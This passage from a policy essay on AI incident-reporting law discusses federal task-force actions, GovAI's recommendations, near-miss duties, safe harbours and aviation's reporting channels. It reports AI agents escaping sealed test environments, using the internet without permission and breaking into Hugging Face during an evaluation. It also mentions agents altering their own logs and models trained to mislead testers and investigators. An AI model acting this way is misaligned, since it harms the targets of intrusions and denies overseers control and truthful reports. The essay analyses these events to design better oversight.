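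Wei and Heim give two examples of how companies respond to gaps in reporting laws. When NHTSA did not clearly specify which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or gave confusing answers. One later recalled its vehicles over the problem NHTSA had identified. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

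### The federal reporting process

The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that reporting and remedying incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that the announcement did not specify how anyone would monitor compliance or what sanctions would apply. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, so a developer that ignored the announcement probably would not have broken any new rule.

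The group adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building the reporting system but did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later, the group's chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications submitted by Anthropic's model as an example of why it was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

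At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting incidents. Participants also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical services to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* mentions that the 2015 law protecting companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. If it lapsed, companies would lose some legal protection just as the government was asking them to share more.

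On 3 December the task force, whose 120 days end in February, met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists no deadline for reporting an incident.

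Whatever Michael produces may also matter in California. SB 53, as published on the legal research site CounselStack, lets the state's emergency office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, California's. A developer could then comply with the federal standard instead. A voluntary federal guideline might become enforceable this way, but one without a deadline would be very unlikely to count as equivalent.

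### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief of September 2026 proposes seven changes to the laws of the American states and the EU:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
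5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that reward candid, early reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix a failure, check that they carry out the plan, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these recommendations respond to the Hugging Face case. The breach happened during an evaluation, and the victim could not tell whose agent had attacked it. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let outsiders investigate, but that they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. An independent body would not have to accept such limits. The last recommendation addresses a failure at Babcock & Wilcox and near Reagan National Airport, where people received warnings and did too little about them.

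Near-miss duties and safe harbours are harder to judge, because each could weaken the reporting it is supposed to improve.

#### A duty to report near misses

A reporting law that covers only serious harm leaves out most of what goes wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18 percent caused minor or temporary harm, and 82 percent caused none. The proportions may be quite different for AI agents, but most of the agent misbehaviour disclosed in 2026 also injured nobody.

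The main objection to a reporting duty is that a company may respond by monitoring less, since every alert might create a near miss that it has to report. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in laws that attach a reporting duty to risk assessments without saying how thorough the assessments must be. The remedy is to require a minimum level of monitoring as well, but this makes the law longer and more expensive to obey. The duty is also hard to enforce for near misses. Nobody outside OpenAI would have known about an agent that failed to escape, so a fine for hiding the event would rarely be a serious threat.

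Vagueness is another problem, as it is with the definitions of an AI hazard and an aviation incident. A company lawyer with a deadline would often have to decide what counted as reportable. Wei and Heim find that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, though they could be compulsory. They also find a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

American law requires aircraft operators to notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and of a short list of other events, including one kind of near miss. Operators must report when a collision-avoidance system orders a pilot flying under instrument rules to climb or descend, and obeying is necessary to avoid a substantial risk of collision. Listing specific events partly solves the problem of defining a reportable near miss, because operators don't have to decide whether every other irregularity in a flight could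 have caused harm.

A similar list for AI might include agents that reach an outside network from a sealed test environment, keep attacking a live target after a monitor raises an alert, or alter their own logs. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission around late May, so such a list would have required the company to report weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The recipient might not have acted, but it could at least have asked why the tests were continuing.

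Less serious near misses could go into periodic summaries, as minor crashes of automated vehicles do. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for models that the public cannot use, partly because engineers could then deal with a problem before writing about it.

#### Safe harbours

A fine for hiding an incident may not persuade a company to report it if the report would prove an offence. Suppose the law fines a developer $1 million when its agent breaks into another company's system, and another $1 million if the developer hides the breach. If the regulator discovers one hidden breach in ten, staying silent costs $200,000 on average, while reporting costs $1 million. If lawmakers keep the fine for the breach, they would have to raise the fine for hiding it above $9 million to make reporting cheaper. If they instead waive the fine for the breach when the developer reports it promptly, reporting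 costs nothing in fines, while silence still costs $200,000 on average.

A safe harbour can make a reporting duty work better, so the two are not alternatives. The example leaves out lawsuits and lost customers. It also leaves out that the original fine was meant to make the developer careful, and a company that always reports would never pay that fine.

Some evidence suggests that this deterrent matters. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 percent. Companies may have taken more care because a prosecutor would hear of their failures. The effect might have been smaller if prosecutors had promised not to act on the reports.

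*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an older proposal from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests both safe harbours and a kind of bond. A developer would make a payment before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. For example, a company that paid $10 million and recovered $2 million a year would lose money if it stopped reporting in the second year. Somebody would still have to judge good faith, and that person would find it as hard as the regulator to discover what the company had left out.

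The task force's discussion in November shows why it matters who a safe harbour protects. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. CNA's account likewise refers to critical infrastructure providers.

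Relief from penalties for those who report incidents would have very different effects depending on whether it covers the victim or the developer. A hospital that an AI agent has broken into may fear a fine for weak security, and relief would make it easier for the hospital to report the break-in. Because the hospital did not build the agent, this relief would not reduce the developer's incentive to be careful. Relief for the developer would reduce that incentive, so the case for it is weaker.

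GovAI proposes only a pilot, which seems right given how little anyone knows about the effect on AI companies. The pilot would need limits like those on the FAA's waiver, and the Cruise case is a good reason to exclude any report that leaves out a material fact the company knew.

### Open models and deployed agents

Most of these rules depend on a large developer running the model and being able to see what it does. The developer of an open model can't see what other people do with the copies they download. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one device to another) that adapted its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, the company that trained the model might have no record of it.

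Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, use this example to criticise New York's RAISE Act, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them. They argue that these criteria are a poor measure of an agent's risk, which depends more on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it has. A weaker model with access to a company's bank account may do more damage than a stronger one that can only answer questions. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the businesses that build agents and those that use them.

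Existing reporting duties would miss many incidents involving AI agents. But a duty on everyone who uses an agent would apply to millions of people, most of whom couldn't tell whether the model, the software around it or their own instructions caused the incident. Criminals who run worms won't report them either. Mandatory reporting is more practical for companies that supply agents, because there are fewer of them and they often keep logs.

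Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, and then others, including the authorities. But many business agents will fall outside the high-risk categories.

Ordinary users need an easy way to report problems voluntarily, and they should be able to start with whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who reported a problem with a product had told the retailer or service provider and 26 percent the manufacturer, but only 10 percent had told a public authority. A law could require the seller to pass on serious complaints. Pesticide reporting in the United States draws on a much wider network of farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and state governments.

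Matias and Zhang also warn that training can reward a model for misleading the people who test it or investigate an incident, and that scientists have no reliable way to limit this problem. A report that relies on the agent's own account of its actions is therefore weak evidence. Both compulsory and voluntary reports need records that the agent could not edit.

### Aviation's two channels

American aviation separates compulsory reporting from its main confidential channel. Operators must report accidents and listed serious events to the NTSB, and they gain no immunity by doing so. Pilots, controllers and mechanics may report almost anything else to NASA, under the protections described earlier. The FAA also has at least eight voluntary programmes for groups including dispatchers, flight attendants and airport staff.

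Wei and Heim looked for similar patterns in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They distinguish between reporting to learn how to prevent incidents and reporting to hold someone responsible for them. One system can in theory do both, but they found this to be rare, because the choices that help with one purpose tend to hinder the other. The FAA's first reporting programme had this problem. They conclude that a government with both aims may need more than one system.

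In these industries, regulators usually run the compulsory systems, which mostly cover deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm. Compulsory reports can make up most of what a regulator receives. By one estimate, manufacturers send 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. Agencies that cannot impose penalties tend to run the systems meant for learning. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to hear about incidents that reflect badly on its own work, which was arguably part of the problem near Reagan National Airport.

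Their study supports combining compulsory and voluntary reporting, though it does not prove that this would work for AI. It draws on American cases and does not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary system would transfer easily, since AI companies compete hard and already keep much technical information to themselves. The railways copied aviation's confidential channel, but it drew few members. Without a reporting requirement alongside it, a protected channel for AI could receive few reports, as the British nanomaterials scheme did.

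Too many reporting channels can also be a problem. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A developer whose AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems could spend the first day working out which agencies to notify. The US Coast Guard has a better system for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, in which callers contact one centre and its staff pass the report to the right agencies. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) also draw on other sectors and call for a shared reporting standard across government, industry and non-profit groups, so that several systems can exchange reports.

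For AI, the compulsory channel could cover physical injury, the theft of a model, unauthorised entry into someone else's system, and the short list of near misses suggested above. A first notice would be due within days, and the regulator could demand logs and impose fines. An organisation with no power to punish would run the protected channel, which would take everything else, including unexplained results.

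The hardest cases arise when nobody yet knows which channel applies. An engineer may send the protected channel a note about odd network traffic and learn a week later that an agent had entered a hospital's server. If the note cannot count in the company's favour, the company's lawyers will want to review every future note before she sends it. But if the note satisfies the legal duty to report, companies will send their worst incidents to the channel that cannot punish them. A fair rule would start the legal deadline when the company has good reason to think the event is reportable, and would keep the engineer's note out of any case against her or the company. The company would still have to send the regulator the facts from its own logs.

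The list of events that must be reported should also be able to change. If the protected channel receives 30 reports of agents escaping through the same kind of component, the regulator could add that event to the list. It could also remove an event that people now understand well. Arnold and Llerena would give regulators a narrow power to make such changes, so that a legislature need not pass a new law each time agents fail in a new way.
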